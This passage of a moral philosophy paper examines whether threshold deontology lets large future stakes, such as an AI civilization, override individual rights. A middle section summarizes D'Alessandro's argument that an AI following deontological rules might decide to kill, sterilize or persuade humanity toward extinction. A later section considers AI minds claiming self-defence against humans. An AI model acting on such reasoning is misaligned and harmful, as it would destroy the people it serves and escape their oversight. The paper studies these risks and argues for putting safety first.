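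Unruh's limits do little to protect rights either, because they restrict only what we must do for the future and leave open what we may do for it. Joshua Gert, whom Mogensen cites, distinguishes the power of a reason to justify an act from its power to require one. The chance to save a life at great risk to my own would justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. It would not require me to give up an afternoon of video games, though the promise would. A reason can therefore be strong enough to permit something that is normally wrong and still too weak to create a duty. If the value of future lives gives us reasons of this kind, killing 8 billion people for their sake could be permissible even though nobody would be obliged to do it.

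### Permanent override

Suppose that potential lives do count towards the threshold, one for one. At Bostrom's rate of 10^13 lives lost for every second of delay in settling space, avoiding a thirteen-minute delay would be enough to justify killing everyone, and avoiding a far shorter one would be enough to override an individual's rights. With a threshold of a million lives, someone could justifiably kill one innocent person to bring settlement forward by a ten-millionth of a second. If saving a single life is enough to justify breaking into a house, someone could justifiably break in to bring settlement forward by a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

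Suppose a driver is taking a part to a launch site when she finds an injured man lying across the road. Moving him to safety would take a minute. If that delays the settlement of the supercluster by a minute, 6 × 10^14 lives are lost, which is 600 million times the threshold, so threshold deontology permits her to drive over him. If Cook is right that it is wrong to allow consequences above the threshold, she is required to do so.

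Very few drivers will ever carry such a cargo, but much of what people do slightly affects how fast technology develops. For example, a thief could give the money to a rocket company, and a government could force engineers to work through the night or imprison people who block the construction of a power station. With so many lives at stake every second, even a tiny effect in the right direction would override almost any right. The threshold would already have been passed, and rights would never bind. Cook says that a threshold deontologist needs to think about overriding constraints only in emergencies, but in this case there would always be an emergency.

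One could reply, with Bostrom, that safety matters far more than haste, but this only changes which infringements the stakes would justify. On his figures, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than ten years of delay, or about 3 × 10^21 lives. It would therefore be permissible to kill people for very slight gains in safety.

Societies that respect rights may well be better at reaching the stars, but that would protect the man in the road only as long as sparing people like him sped things up. A requirement to use the least harmful means does not protect him either. It forbids harming someone only when a less harmful way would get the same result, and if trillions of lives are lost with every second of delay, a slower way never gets the same result.

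Threshold deontologists do not believe that rights are permanently overridden, so they would have to give up their theory if it implied that they are. They could become absolutists, but then they would have to let the bomb go off. Their other option is to limit what counts towards the threshold.

### A cap, a proportion, or no forgone goods

There are at least three ways to do this. One could cap the stakes, so that nothing counts for more than the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. One could measure the stakes as a proportion of all the value the future could hold, and require, say, a millionth of it for each person killed. Or one could count only losses that someone suffers and exclude forgone goods (goods that never come about). The table shows what each rule would allow if the future could hold 10^30 lives. It assumes a threshold of a million lives per victim, except under the proportional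 rule.

| Act | No limit | Cap | Proportion | No forgone goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to stop a bomb that would kill ten million | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Kill one person to bring space settlement forward by a second | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kill everyone to create an AI civilization of 10^30 lives | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

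With a cap of 8 billion lives and a threshold of a million per victim, we could not justify killing more than 8,000 people in a single act. This protects humanity as a whole but does not protect the man in the road. To protect him, we would have to lower the cap below a million lives, and then we could not kill one person to stop the bomb either.

Even humanity would not be completely safe. Killing 8,000 people to bring settlement forward by 0.8 milliseconds would be within the cap, but a million such acts would kill everyone alive to save 800 seconds. If one person planned all of these acts, we could judge his plan as a whole, as with Janik's plan to pull strangers into the blast area, but this would not work if a million killers acted independently.

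The cap might be more convincing as a claim about value itself. Perhaps each additional life adds less value the more lives there are, so that the total levels off. This contradicts the Archimedean assumption, but it also has a worse problem. If the future will contain 10^30 lives, the 10^13 lives lost in a second add almost nothing to its value. But the ten million people threatened by the bomb add even less, so saving them would not justify killing anyone.

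A proportional threshold has the same defect. A second's delay loses one part in 10^17 of the future's lives, far below the threshold of a millionth. But the ten million people in the city are only one part in 10^23, so it would be wrong to kill one person to save them. Suppose astronomers discovered that the part of the universe we can reach is much smaller than they had thought, and could hold only ten trillion lives. Ten million people would then be a millionth of the total, and it would be barely permissible to kill one person to stop the bomb. It is hard to believe that what we owe to people in a city depends on how many others could live in distant galaxies.

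One could instead measure the proportion against the number of people alive today. Ten million is one in 800 of them, which seems large enough to matter. But if potential lives still count, a one-second delay loses 1,250 times as many lives as there are people today, and the override is again permanent.

The proportional rule forbids the test case, since killing 8 billion people would require a gain of 8,000 times all the value the future could hold. But it does so only because the threshold rises with the number of victims. If a millionth of the future's value were enough to justify any killing, however many people died, the rule would permit killing everyone, since replacing a biological civilization of 10^27 lives with a digital one of 10^30 would gain 99.9 per cent of the value available. The rule would then forbid killing one person to save a city but permit killing everyone to replace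 humanity, getting both cases wrong.

Excluding forgone goods gives the answers most people want in all three cases. The people in the city have lives to lose, but when lives never begin because of delay or because nobody creates artificial minds, no one exists to be deprived of them. The exclusion also leaves the theory sensitive to large stakes. About two people die every second, so an invention that ended death would save roughly a million people now alive for every six days it came sooner, and all of those lives would count. Threshold deontologists had stakes of about this size in mind.

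Excluding forgone goods only because this gives convenient answers would be ad hoc, and Alexander already suspects threshold deontologists of patching their theory whenever a counterexample appears. They need an independent reason to think that a good that never comes about differs from a loss.

### AI systems that follow deontological rules

A machine that ignored future goods might still be dangerous if it counted future harms. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that several standard versions of deontology could lead a powerful AI that followed them to want humanity to end, even though deontological rules forbid harming people.

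The version closest to threshold deontology is what he calls moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming are much stronger, though not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for benefiting. From this he derives an argument against having children, adapted from the philosopher David Benatar:

1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
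3. Harmful acts are impermissible unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So procreation is impermissible.

Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the third step, or to deny that parents harm a child just by having it. An AI system might instead accept the conclusion, and would then be appalled by people's plans to use it to settle the galaxy or create vast numbers of digital minds.

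This does not immediately imply that the system would kill anyone, because constraints do not usually permit an agent to do wrong to stop others from doing wrong. But some deontologists think an agent may commit a smaller wrong now to avoid a larger one later. If the system expected humans to make it help create 10^23 people, it might decide to kill about 10^10 humans painlessly first, which D'Alessandro calls "an easy choice". With stricter rules, it might try to sterilize us or persuade us to stop having children. An AI much better than us at persuasion might succeed, and D'Alessandro thinks even a voluntary extinction could be a tragedy if it happened this way.

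Non-aggregative deontology is no safer. One proposal for choosing between groups of different sizes is to toss a coin weighted by their numbers. D'Alessandro calculates that an AI using this method to choose between human extinction and the deaths of half the population would have a one-in-three chance of choosing extinction.

D'Alessandro mentions threshold deontology only in a footnote, but its effect on his argument is fairly clear. A system with an absolute ban on killing would not kill us to avoid creating people later. If the ban had a threshold of a million lives per victim, the system could kill all 8 billion of us to prevent harms equivalent to 8 × 10^15 deaths. A future with 10^23 people would exceed that threshold, since all of them would eventually die. The threshold therefore makes this system more dangerous than an absolute ban would.

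Excluding forgone goods makes the problem even worse. The system would count the pain that future people would suffer if humanity survived, but not their happiness, because that happiness would be a forgone good if humanity ended.

One could tell the system to weigh the good in each life against the bad and count only lives too miserable to be worth living. This rule is sensible but insufficient, because if one life in ten million were that bad, a future of 10^23 people would still contain 10^16 such lives, which is above the threshold. The system would have to exclude both the good and the bad in the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives. But most of us would allow someone to break down an innocent neighbour's door to stop a sadist from creating a trillion minds to torture, which is difficult to explain if the suffering of those minds does not count.

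D'Alessandro points out that giving the system an absolute ban on killing, with no threshold, is harder than it sounds. Almost every act has some chance of killing someone, so a system that avoided all such acts could do almost nothing. If it could take risks below some level, that level would be arbitrary, and the rule still would not settle which of two forbidden acts to choose. A system that had to cause either a thousand deaths or the end of humanity would need to rank the thousand deaths as less bad.

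I think the most important difference between people and machines in D'Alessandro's discussion is that people do not simply follow their theories. Someone whose favourite moral theory turned out to permit killing everyone would probably conclude that the theory was flawed, but we can't rely on an AI system to do the same. A threshold deontologist who estimated that the stakes had crossed the threshold would check his figures, talk to other people and very likely refuse to act, whereas a system that compared *S* with *T(C)* might just act. D'Alessandro therefore recommends putting safety before morality when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible. If we stop a machine from doing something that turns out to be right, we can usually change our minds later, but we can't reverse human extinction.

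## Whether a good that never comes about can count as a catastrophe

Philosophers introduced thresholds on rights for disasters like the bombing of a city, in which particular people die. Anyone who wants the value of an AI civilization to count towards a threshold has to explain why its absence, which deprives nobody of anything, is a disaster in the same sense.

### Harm averted and benefit secured

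In another version of the bomb case, Johnson lets Janik save millions of people by killing one bystander, and she notes that moderate deontologists find it implausible that this would be wrong. We can compare a case like hers with one in which nobody is in danger:

- **Rescue:** A bomb will kill a million people. Janik can stop it only with a part that is inside an innocent bystander, and removing the part will kill him.
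- **Creation:** An automated station on an empty planet could raise a million people, who would all have happy lives. Janik can start it only with a part that is inside an innocent bystander, and removing the part will kill him.

In both cases the bystander loses the same amount, and a million good lives depend on his death. But many people who would let Janik kill him in Rescue would be appalled if Janik killed him in Creation, and raising the number of lives to a billion hardly changes their reaction.

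An obvious explanation is that Janik averts a harm in Rescue and only secures a benefit in Creation, but saving a life seems to do both. Averting a harm means stopping someone from losing something she has or from ending up in a bad condition, while securing a benefit means bringing about a good that would otherwise be missing. Death is bad for most people chiefly because it takes away good years they would have had, so Janik also secures those years for everyone he saves from the bomb. A defender of replacement could say that both cases offer tens of millions of years of happy life, and that it makes no difference who gets them.

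But it does make a difference, because in Rescue existing people will go without those years if Janik refuses. Suppose the part would instead complete a drug that gives a million living people forty extra years of health. We would probably call this a benefit, since they would reach a normal age without it. Still, each of them would die sooner if Janik refused, so their loss could count towards a threshold, though perhaps for less than a million deaths at age thirty. In Creation, nobody would be worse off if he refused. A forgone good, in the sense that matters for thresholds, is one whose absence leaves nobody worse off.

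Not all definitions of threshold deontology draw this line. Cook's definition covers only harm prevented. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, starts from the principle that some ways of harming people are wrong even "for the sake of producing a comparable but greater benefit for others". A large enough benefit might then override the ban. But the benefit has to go to somebody, and it is debatable whether the million people in Creation would be better off than if they had never existed.

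### Happy and miserable children

Most people think a couple has no duty to conceive a child, even if they know it would be happy, but does have a duty not to conceive one whose life would be full of suffering. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry. The first judgment supports not counting forgone goods as catastrophes. If the happiness of a possible child cannot oblige a couple to give up some money and sleep, it is hard to see how it could override a stranger's right to life. Increasing the number of possible children does not seem to change this, since a couple who forgo having ten happy children do nothing worse than a couple who forgo having one.

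The asymmetry looks less arbitrary when we ask who could complain. A couple who create a miserable child have made someone suffer, but a couple who decline to create a happy one have done nothing to anyone. The same explanation applies to the sadist about to create a trillion minds to torture, because those minds would exist and suffer if nobody stopped him.

But Mogensen points out that if humanity continues, some people will certainly have lives not worth living, for example because of terrible genetic diseases. If, as the asymmetry implies, their suffering counts and everyone else's happiness does not, it seems that we ought to end all sentient life, or at least have far fewer descendants. D'Alessandro feared that an AI system might draw a similar conclusion from deontological rules.

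Jeff McMahan considered a partial solution, on which the good things in a possible person's life give us no reason to create her but can still cancel the bad things in it. Mogensen doubts that good things could outweigh a reason if they give us none themselves. He also notes that on McMahan's suggestion, the good in one life cancels only the bad in that life, so happy people could not make up for miserable ones. He proposes instead that we do have a reason to create a happy life, and that it is stronger the better the life would be. This reason can justify creating the life but never require it, whereas misery gives us reasons that can require us not to create a life. On this view, a couple may have a happy child even if this makes their existing children somewhat worse off, and humanity may continue even though some lives will be terrible.

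For a threshold deontologist, Mogensen's proposal permits too much, since 10^30 happy lives could then justify almost anything. Rhys Southan, who summarized Mogensen's paper, suggests that the far future's justifying strength may be enough to justify neglecting moral duties such as helping people who exist now. Neglecting people is much less serious than killing them, but the proposal does not explain why the far future would justify only neglect.

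A threshold deontologist could adopt a narrower rule, on which happy lives cancel miserable ones but never count in favour of infringing a right:

*S = L + max(0, B − G)*

L stands for the losses that the act prevents for individuals who exist either way. B is the total badness of the miserable lives the act stops from beginning, and G is the total goodness of the happy lives it stops from beginning. An AI system that killed everyone to prevent 10^16 miserable lives among 10^23 would also prevent far more happiness than misery, so B − G would be negative and S would be zero. The suffering of the sadist's victims would count in full because they would have no happiness to offset it. In Creation, Janik prevents no losses and no misery, so S is again zero.

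Mogensen might ask how happiness can outweigh misery here and yet never help to justify a killing. But reasons often work this way. The pleasure of World Cup viewers outweighs the annoyance of people who wanted to watch a film, though no amount of that pleasure justifies leaving Jones under the equipment.

### Hiroko's choice

Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid the dispute about whether it is good to add people. They argue that we could greatly improve the future by raising people's average well-being, even if their number stayed about the same. Mogensen replies that we may have no duty to do this either, because raising the average would also change who exists.

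He imagines a woman called Hiroko who plans to have a child but has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. He thinks it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but he argues that she doesn't have to:

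1. If she could have only a blind child or no child, she might permissibly have the blind child.
2. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she might permissibly have no child.
3. So she may have the blind child even when she could have a sighted one instead, unless someone can explain why this choice is different.

The argument only shifts the burden of proof, because permissibility is not always transitive. The philosopher Joe Horton describes a case where a similar inference fails. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and you can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It is permissible to save neither. It would also be permissible to save one if you couldn't save both. But since you can save both for the same sacrifice, it is wrong to save only one. Hiroko's case is different because the sighted child she never conceives has no complaint against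 anyone, whereas the child you leave in the building has a complaint against you.

Mogensen rejects other explanations. One is that in the first case a ban on having the blind child would demand too much, since Hiroko would have to remain childless. He answers that she would still be free to have the child even if we suppose she would be equally content without children. Another is that she harms the blind child when she could have provided similar benefits without the harm. But a doctor who can save only one of two patients may save the one who will recover painfully, even if the other would recover without pain.

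The value at stake in a single pregnancy is small, but Mogensen imagines the choice being repeated. If Hiroko is permitted to conceive without waiting in one case, she is permitted to do so every time she faces the same choice, and to plan in advance to do so. The difference in value between this plan and a plan to wait every time grows without limit as the number of repetitions increases. One future can therefore be better than another by any amount without our having a duty to choose it.

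If Mogensen is right, we have no duty to replace ourselves merely because artificial minds would have better lives. Savulescu holds that parents should choose the best child they could have, and Shiller extended this principle to the species. Mogensen notes that people who think Hiroko should wait for a sighted child don't usually think she should wait for one with superhuman senses, and nobody thinks she ought to have a human child rather than breed a horse. Replacing healthy humans with happier machines looks more like waiting for a child with superhuman senses. But Mogensen admits that it is unclear which intuition we should distrust, and Savulescu's followers can say that Hiroko should wait in both cases.

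His conclusion is also hard to accept when applied to climate change. If Hiroko has no duty to wait, we may have no duty to spare distant generations a ruined climate, so long as their lives are worth living and nobody who would exist either way suffers. Many people will be more confident that we do have this duty than that Hiroko is permitted to conceive now.

Mogensen's argument is about what we may refuse to do, but the test case is about what we may do to other people, where repetition is less useful. If Hiroko may not kill a neighbour to have one happy child, she may not plan to kill a thousand neighbours to have a thousand. But the killer in the test case would gain more than 10^20 lives for each victim, and we can't learn anything about that ratio by repeating a one-for-one exchange. The judgment that Janik may not kill the bystander in Creation is better evidence.

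### The future that extinction would cut off

Judgments about human extinction are the best evidence that a good that never comes about can count as a catastrophe. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second war was worse than the first by much more than the first was worse than peace, because civilization might otherwise have a very long future. If he is right, most of what makes extinction bad is that good things never come about.

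The total view, which ranks populations by the sum of the well-being in them, easily explains Parfit's judgment. On this view, a new happy life adds as much value as the same number of happy years added to an existing life. But the total view is a theory of which outcomes are better, and a deontologist can accept it without letting every improvement count towards a threshold. Chappell and others think we have reasons to create good lives. Most of us are glad to be alive, and if the misery in a life is a reason not to create it, it would be odd if the joy were no reason to create it. This seems right, but we can have a reason to create good lives that doesn't justify killing for them.

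To test whether a lost future could justify a killing, we need a case without the deaths that usually accompany extinction. Suppose a virus is about to make everyone permanently infertile but do no other harm, and machines will look after the last humans in comfort. Janik can stop the virus only by killing a bystander. Many people would probably say that he may do so, which looks like a counterexample to the view that forgone goods cannot count as a catastrophe.

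But the virus would also cause enormous losses to the living. Many people who want children would never have them. Much of other people's work, such as cancer research, would lose most of its point. Samuel Scheffler has argued that we depend on the existence of future generations in this way much more than we notice. These losses could explain why Janik may kill one person. If everyone alive had happily decided to have no children and didn't care what came afterwards, killing a bystander to keep humanity going would be much harder to defend.

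The test case is a problem for anyone who still counts the unborn generations as part of the catastrophe. If it is a catastrophe that 10^27 humans will never exist, it is hard to deny that it would be a greater one for 10^30 equally happy artificial minds never to exist.

One might answer that humanity has a special value. Lavazza and Vilaça rely on Guy Kahane's argument that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the overall value of the domain it belongs to. If there is no other valuable life in the universe, life on Earth contributes all of the universe's value, and our extinction might end all value. But this argument makes us important only as long as we are alone. A conscious AI civilization would have value too, and if it had enough, we would contribute very little of the total. Lavazza and Vilaça also report Murphy's objection to the idea that we must bring people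 into existence so that they can enjoy the benefits of human life. He warns that this idea may justify seeking human extinction if we could give our descendants greater goods by moving them away from human nature.

Another answer is that a human future is already under way, whereas someone would have to start an artificial one. But if companies came close to building an AI civilization and nobody was trying to stop them, the artificial future would be the one under way, and a government that intervened would be cutting it off. It would be strange if minds that do not yet exist began to count because a project to create them was close to succeeding.

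One could also appeal to partiality. Parents may spend money on their own children instead of on strangers who need it more, and perhaps we may likewise care more about human descendants than about machines. That seems reasonable, but successionists like Moravec think of the machines as their descendants. And if the human future matters because of its place in our lives, the loss that counts towards the threshold is our own, which is again a harm to living people.

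Excluding both futures is simpler and fairer. It does not force the threshold deontologist to treat extinction as a minor matter. In the case of the engineer and the automated system, the deaths of people now alive would alone exceed a threshold of a million lives.

### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer proposed the best-known threshold for real decisions. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he used Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a situation in which a state may override the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. According to Per Sandin's *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2008), Walzer requires the danger to be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". In a later essay, Walzer described it as a danger to "our deepest values and our collective survival". He hesitantly defends his main example, Britain's bombing of German cities when it faced defeat by the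 Nazis in 1940.

Other writers make the conditions more specific. Two of the conditions in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* are that the state is the victim of aggression and that it is about to lose the war. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the doctrine as "tightly cabined" because it permits only attacks that are necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Walzer also thinks that the constraint still applies when a state overrides it, and that those who override it are guilty of something.

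All of these conditions are about survival, so they don't apply to an AI civilization that nobody has built. Walzer does not justify atrocities by their long-term benefits, even when those benefits consist in preventing harm. In Dissent's *50 Years After Hiroshima*, he considers the argument that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 because the bombing of Japan was so frightening. He thinks this may well be true, in which case the bombing's benefits were President Truman's "moral luck," but he still thinks the bombing was wrong.

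Walzer's view of regime change bears even more closely on replacement. In the preface to the fourth edition of his book, he denies that replacing a bad government with a better one is by itself a just cause for war. Aggression and massacre are just causes, but a regime that is capable of massacre and is not committing one is not liable to attack. If foreign troops have to overthrow a government to stop it from killing people, they may then try to establish a democracy. The prospect of a better regime therefore cannot justify starting a war, though establishing one can become an aim once the war is justified on other grounds.

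Under the doctrine, people in a supreme emergency may do what is necessary to avert the disaster only if they do not cause an even worse one. This limit applies directly to the test case because, as Sandin notes, Walzer's only example of a worse disaster is "the destruction of humanity itself".

Sandin doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Communities and ways of life have often disappeared without morality ending. And if the survival of a community matters more than any number of lives, it might be permissible, absurdly, to save a small community by killing a far larger number of people, as long as the deaths were spread widely enough that no other community disappeared. *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* interprets Walzer more charitably, as valuing political communities only because they matter to the individuals in them. On that reading, a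 civilization without any members has nobody to matter to, so its absence is not an emergency for anyone.

### Minds that already exist

Suppose, however, that 50 billion conscious artificial minds are already running and will die within a month unless someone displaces humanity from the land and power they need. These minds have lives to lose, so their deaths would not be forgone goods. The procreation asymmetry and Hiroko's choice are no longer relevant, because the minds already exist.

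Walzer's doctrine might even apply to AI minds. In a passage about Israel in 1967, *Just and Unjust Wars* describes self-defence as a right that any political community has "merely because it is there", however it became a state. A community of machines might claim the same right, even if its makers had created what was at stake. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron (2020) considers whether our enemies could also invoke the doctrine. If they could, AI minds might be able to invoke it against us.

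The closest human case is Sandin's Flu Bug Hatchery. A group of poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly flu virus is emerging among them. The farmers don't know about it, and there is no time to explain. To prevent a pandemic that would nearly wipe out our community, we would have to isolate the farmers or force them to take drugs that sometimes kill. If we may do this to the farmers, the machines might be permitted to do something similar to us.

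But the farmers are the source of the danger, even if they are innocent, whereas we would only be using resources that the minds need. Killing us for those resources would be more like taking the healthy patient's organs. Sandin's remedies are also much milder than killing everyone, which would bring about the disaster that Walzer's limit rules out.

The deaths of 50 billion minds would be a catastrophe on any view that counts them as we count ourselves, but that is only about six deaths for each living human. If the threshold for killing one person were a million lives saved, saving all 50 billion could justify killing at most 50,000 people. Forcing people to leave their homes would be easier to justify. If the threshold for that were five lives per person moved, six would be enough, provided that each person had somewhere to live afterwards. We would also need to know that the minds would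 die, because if someone could store them and restart them later, they would lose only time.

Much depends on whether the minds have rights as well as feelings. *Outline of the Dual Value Theory* extends the duty not to harm others to all sentient beings, but gives stronger protection to those with rights, whom we may not harm merely because others would benefit more. It allows trade-offs between sentient beings that lack rights. If the minds were sentient but had no rights, their deaths would still count, but we would need less reason to switch some of them off to save ourselves. If they had rights like ours, killing 50 billion of them to save 8 billion of us would be no easier to justify than their killing us to save themselves.

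A defender of replacement could still argue that the stakes are astronomical without relying on the creation of new minds. An artificial mind might run for ten million centuries, the span that Newberry uses for the Solar System. If we measure the loss in years, each mind that dies now loses about ten million human lifetimes, and 50 billion minds together lose 5 × 10^17 lifetimes. That is more than sixty times the 8 × 10^15 lives needed to justify killing everyone. But if the German constitutional court was right that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, a mind should not get more protection because it has longer to live, and the deaths of 50 billion minds would count as 50 billion deaths.

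## Setting the threshold by numbers

If deaths count towards a threshold but lives that never begin do not, a threshold deontologist still has to say how many deaths are enough to meet it. For a single victim she only has to pick a number, but for many victims she must also decide how the number killed affects the number who have to be saved. That decision matters a great deal when the victims are all of humanity.

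### Total, difference and ratio

She could look only at the total number of people saved. She could subtract the people killed, which gives a difference, or divide by them, which gives a ratio. If we set each threshold at 1,000 to make comparison easy, killing is permissible only when:

- **Total:** saved ≥ 1,000
- **Difference:** saved − killed ≥ 1,000
- **Ratio:** saved ÷ killed ≥ 1,000

Philosophers have seldom had to choose between these rules, because most of their cases have one victim. When Janik kills one bystander to save 10,001 people, Johnson counts a net gain of 10,000 lives, which is a difference, but a total or a ratio of 10,001 would have served her just as well. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, know of no version of threshold deontology that explicitly chooses between difference and ratio. With more victims, the rules come apart:

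| Act | Total | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 1,000 | Permitted (1,000) | Forbidden (999) | Permitted (1,000) |
| Kill 10,000 to save 20,000 | Permitted (20,000) | Permitted (10,000) | Forbidden (2) |
| Kill 2,000 to save 1,000 | Permitted (1,000) | Forbidden (−1,000) | Forbidden (0.5) |

Nobody should accept the total rule on its own, since it permits killing more people than one saves. The choice between difference and ratio is harder. Suppose a plague is about to kill everyone who isn't immune, and doctors can make a cure only from the organs of the immune. With 8 billion people alive, the difference rule permits the doctors to kill almost 4 billion immune people to save everyone else, if they need that many, while the ratio rule permits them to kill just under 8 million.

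The difference rule sets a fixed threshold, so it protects each person less as the number of victims grows. To justify killing all 8 billion of us, it requires only 1.000000125 lives saved per victim, barely more than one for one. The total rule is no harder to satisfy when the victims are all of humanity than when there is one victim. Only the ratio rule protects each person equally however many victims there are, because its threshold rises in proportion to their number. It requires saving 8 trillion lives to justify killing everyone.

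The choice of rule would decide whether someone may displace us to save the 50 billion artificial minds that will otherwise die. Killing all 8 billion of us to save them would be a net gain of 42 billion lives, which easily satisfies the difference rule, but the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is only 6.25. If possible lives counted, 10^30 of them would satisfy all three rules.

Nelkin and colleagues give a reason to prefer the ratio. Killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to killing one person to save two, a hundred times over. If it is wrong to do this once, it is hard to see how doing it a hundred times at once could be right. Yet a difference rule with a threshold of 1,000 forbids killing one person to save two but permits killing 1,000 to save 2,000.

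A ratio can mislead too, because it is an average. Suppose one killing would save 1,999 people and a second would save only one. Together they save 2,000 people and kill two, a ratio of 1,000 to one, but the second killing only exchanges one life for another. The ratio therefore has to hold for each additional victim, not just for the act as a whole.

Very large differences also seem to matter. If killing a million people were the only way to save 900 million, a ratio rule set at 1,000 would forbid it, and 899 million more people would die. Nelkin and colleagues leave open a formula that uses both difference and ratio. If a large enough difference were sufficient by itself, saving a large enough population of existing minds could justify killing all of us, whatever the ratio. If the formula required both a large difference and a high ratio, it would protect humanity, but the 900 million would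 still die.

### Experiments on ratio and difference

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, tested which of these numbers ordinary people respond to. For the first study, they recruited 122 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 110 who passed an attention check. Each participant read one version of a story about Harry, who can save some people from a terrorist attack, but only with a plan that kills or risks killing one or more bystanders. In one version, the bystander had only a small chance of dying. In the others, all the deaths and rescues were certain. Participants rated their confidence that Harry should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

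Study 2a used the same story and kept 135 of 158 recruits. Study 2b kept 129 of 149 and used a more detailed story, in which someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house. Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field below.

| Study | Killed | Saved | Ratio | Difference | Mean rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 1.01 | 1 | −2.23 | 27% |
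| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 2.20 | 80% |
| 2a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.16 | 49% |
| 2a | 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.00 | 48% |
| 2a | 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 2b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 2b | 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 2.30 | 80% |
| 2b | 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 1.85 | 77% |

The results of the first study fit neither a total nor a difference rule. Harry saves 100 people whether he kills 99 or one, but most participants opposed killing 99 and supported killing one. Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both gain a single life, yet participants were much less confident about killing the 99. The difference in mean ratings was statistically significant, although the difference in the share in favour (27 versus 48 per cent) was not. In studies 2a and 2b, where the ratio of people saved to people killed stayed at two, raising the difference from one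 life to 100 had no significant effect.

Ryazanov and colleagues warn that they designed studies 2a and 2b to detect only a medium-to-large effect, so failing to find one is not very informative by itself. They conclude that any effect of the difference must be much smaller than the effect of the ratio. They also note that people were far more willing to act in the missile story and suggest that concrete detail may explain this. Another explanation is that Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, whereas the people in the field die as a side effect, like the worker on the trolley's side track.

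Ryazanov and colleagues think that these judgments are consistent with threshold deontology and not with consequentialism or absolutism. Each participant rated only one version, so the first study did not show anyone changing their judgment as the numbers changed. But if everyone had been either a strict consequentialist or an absolutist, support would have been about the same in every group. It rose from 27 to 80 per cent, so if the groups were otherwise alike, about half of the people had a threshold between those two plans.

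Participants may have doubted the story, which complicates this inference. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that people often don't believe an experimenter who says an outcome is certain. A consequentialist who gave Harry's plan a 5 per cent chance of failing would refuse to kill 99 people to save 100, because he would expect to save only 95. But he would refuse to kill one person to save two only if he thought the plan had at least a 50 per cent chance of failing, and about half of the participants did not support even that killing. Nelkin and colleagues rule out another consequentialist explanation, that people count a killing as worse than an ordinary death. Terrorists would kill the people Harry fails to save, so those deaths would be killings too.

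None of this shows where the threshold should be. Ryazanov and colleagues treat judgments about cases as evidence within what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. They say that an act isn't permissible just because most people think it is. The studies give some support to the ratio rule, which also has an independent argument behind it. But people may have responded to the ratio only because they tend to perceive quantities in proportion, so that the step from 100 to 200 feels no larger than the step from one to two. In that case, ignoring the difference between those steps would be a failure of imagination, not a moral insight. Participants also had to say whether Harry *should* act, so someone who thought he was permitted to kill but not required to might have answered either way.

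These results don't support conclusions about the end of humanity, because the largest group in either story had 200 members and everyone Harry or Bob could save already existed. If the results did extend that far, they would not be reassuring, since four in five participants would let Harry kill one person to save 100, and a ratio threshold of 100 would let 800 billion lives justify killing everyone alive.

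### Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis

Total, difference and ratio rules all add up what different people gain. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) argues that we may not add up gains in this way when we override someone's claim, her term for a right held against a particular person. She begins with the Tradeoff Idea, which says that one may infringe a claim if and only if doing so would be sufficiently better for the people who gain than respecting it would be for the person who holds it.

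How much better depends on how stringent the claim is, and Thomson thinks a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the holder. If kicking a man in the shin would only bruise him, his claim against the kick is weak, and one may kick him to save four lives. If a disease would make the kick fatal, his claim against it is at least as stringent as his claim not to be killed.

The Tradeoff Idea would still permit too much if the benefit could consist of tiny satisfactions for a very large number of people. Thomson therefore proposes the High-Threshold Thesis, under which one may infringe a claim only if at least one person's gain would be large enough to justify the infringement by itself. She thinks no gain to one person could justify killing another, so under the thesis no number of such gains could justify it either. She draws the same conclusion about blinding someone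 or cutting off his legs.

She knows that people become nervous when the numbers get large: "Hundreds! Billions! The whole population of Asia!" She suspects they feel that the victim ought to volunteer. Perhaps he ought to, but that does not entitle anyone to force him, just as the Red Cross may not take blood from people who ought to give it and don't. The same reasoning applies to Shiller's claim that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. Even if he is right, nobody may kill us for declining.

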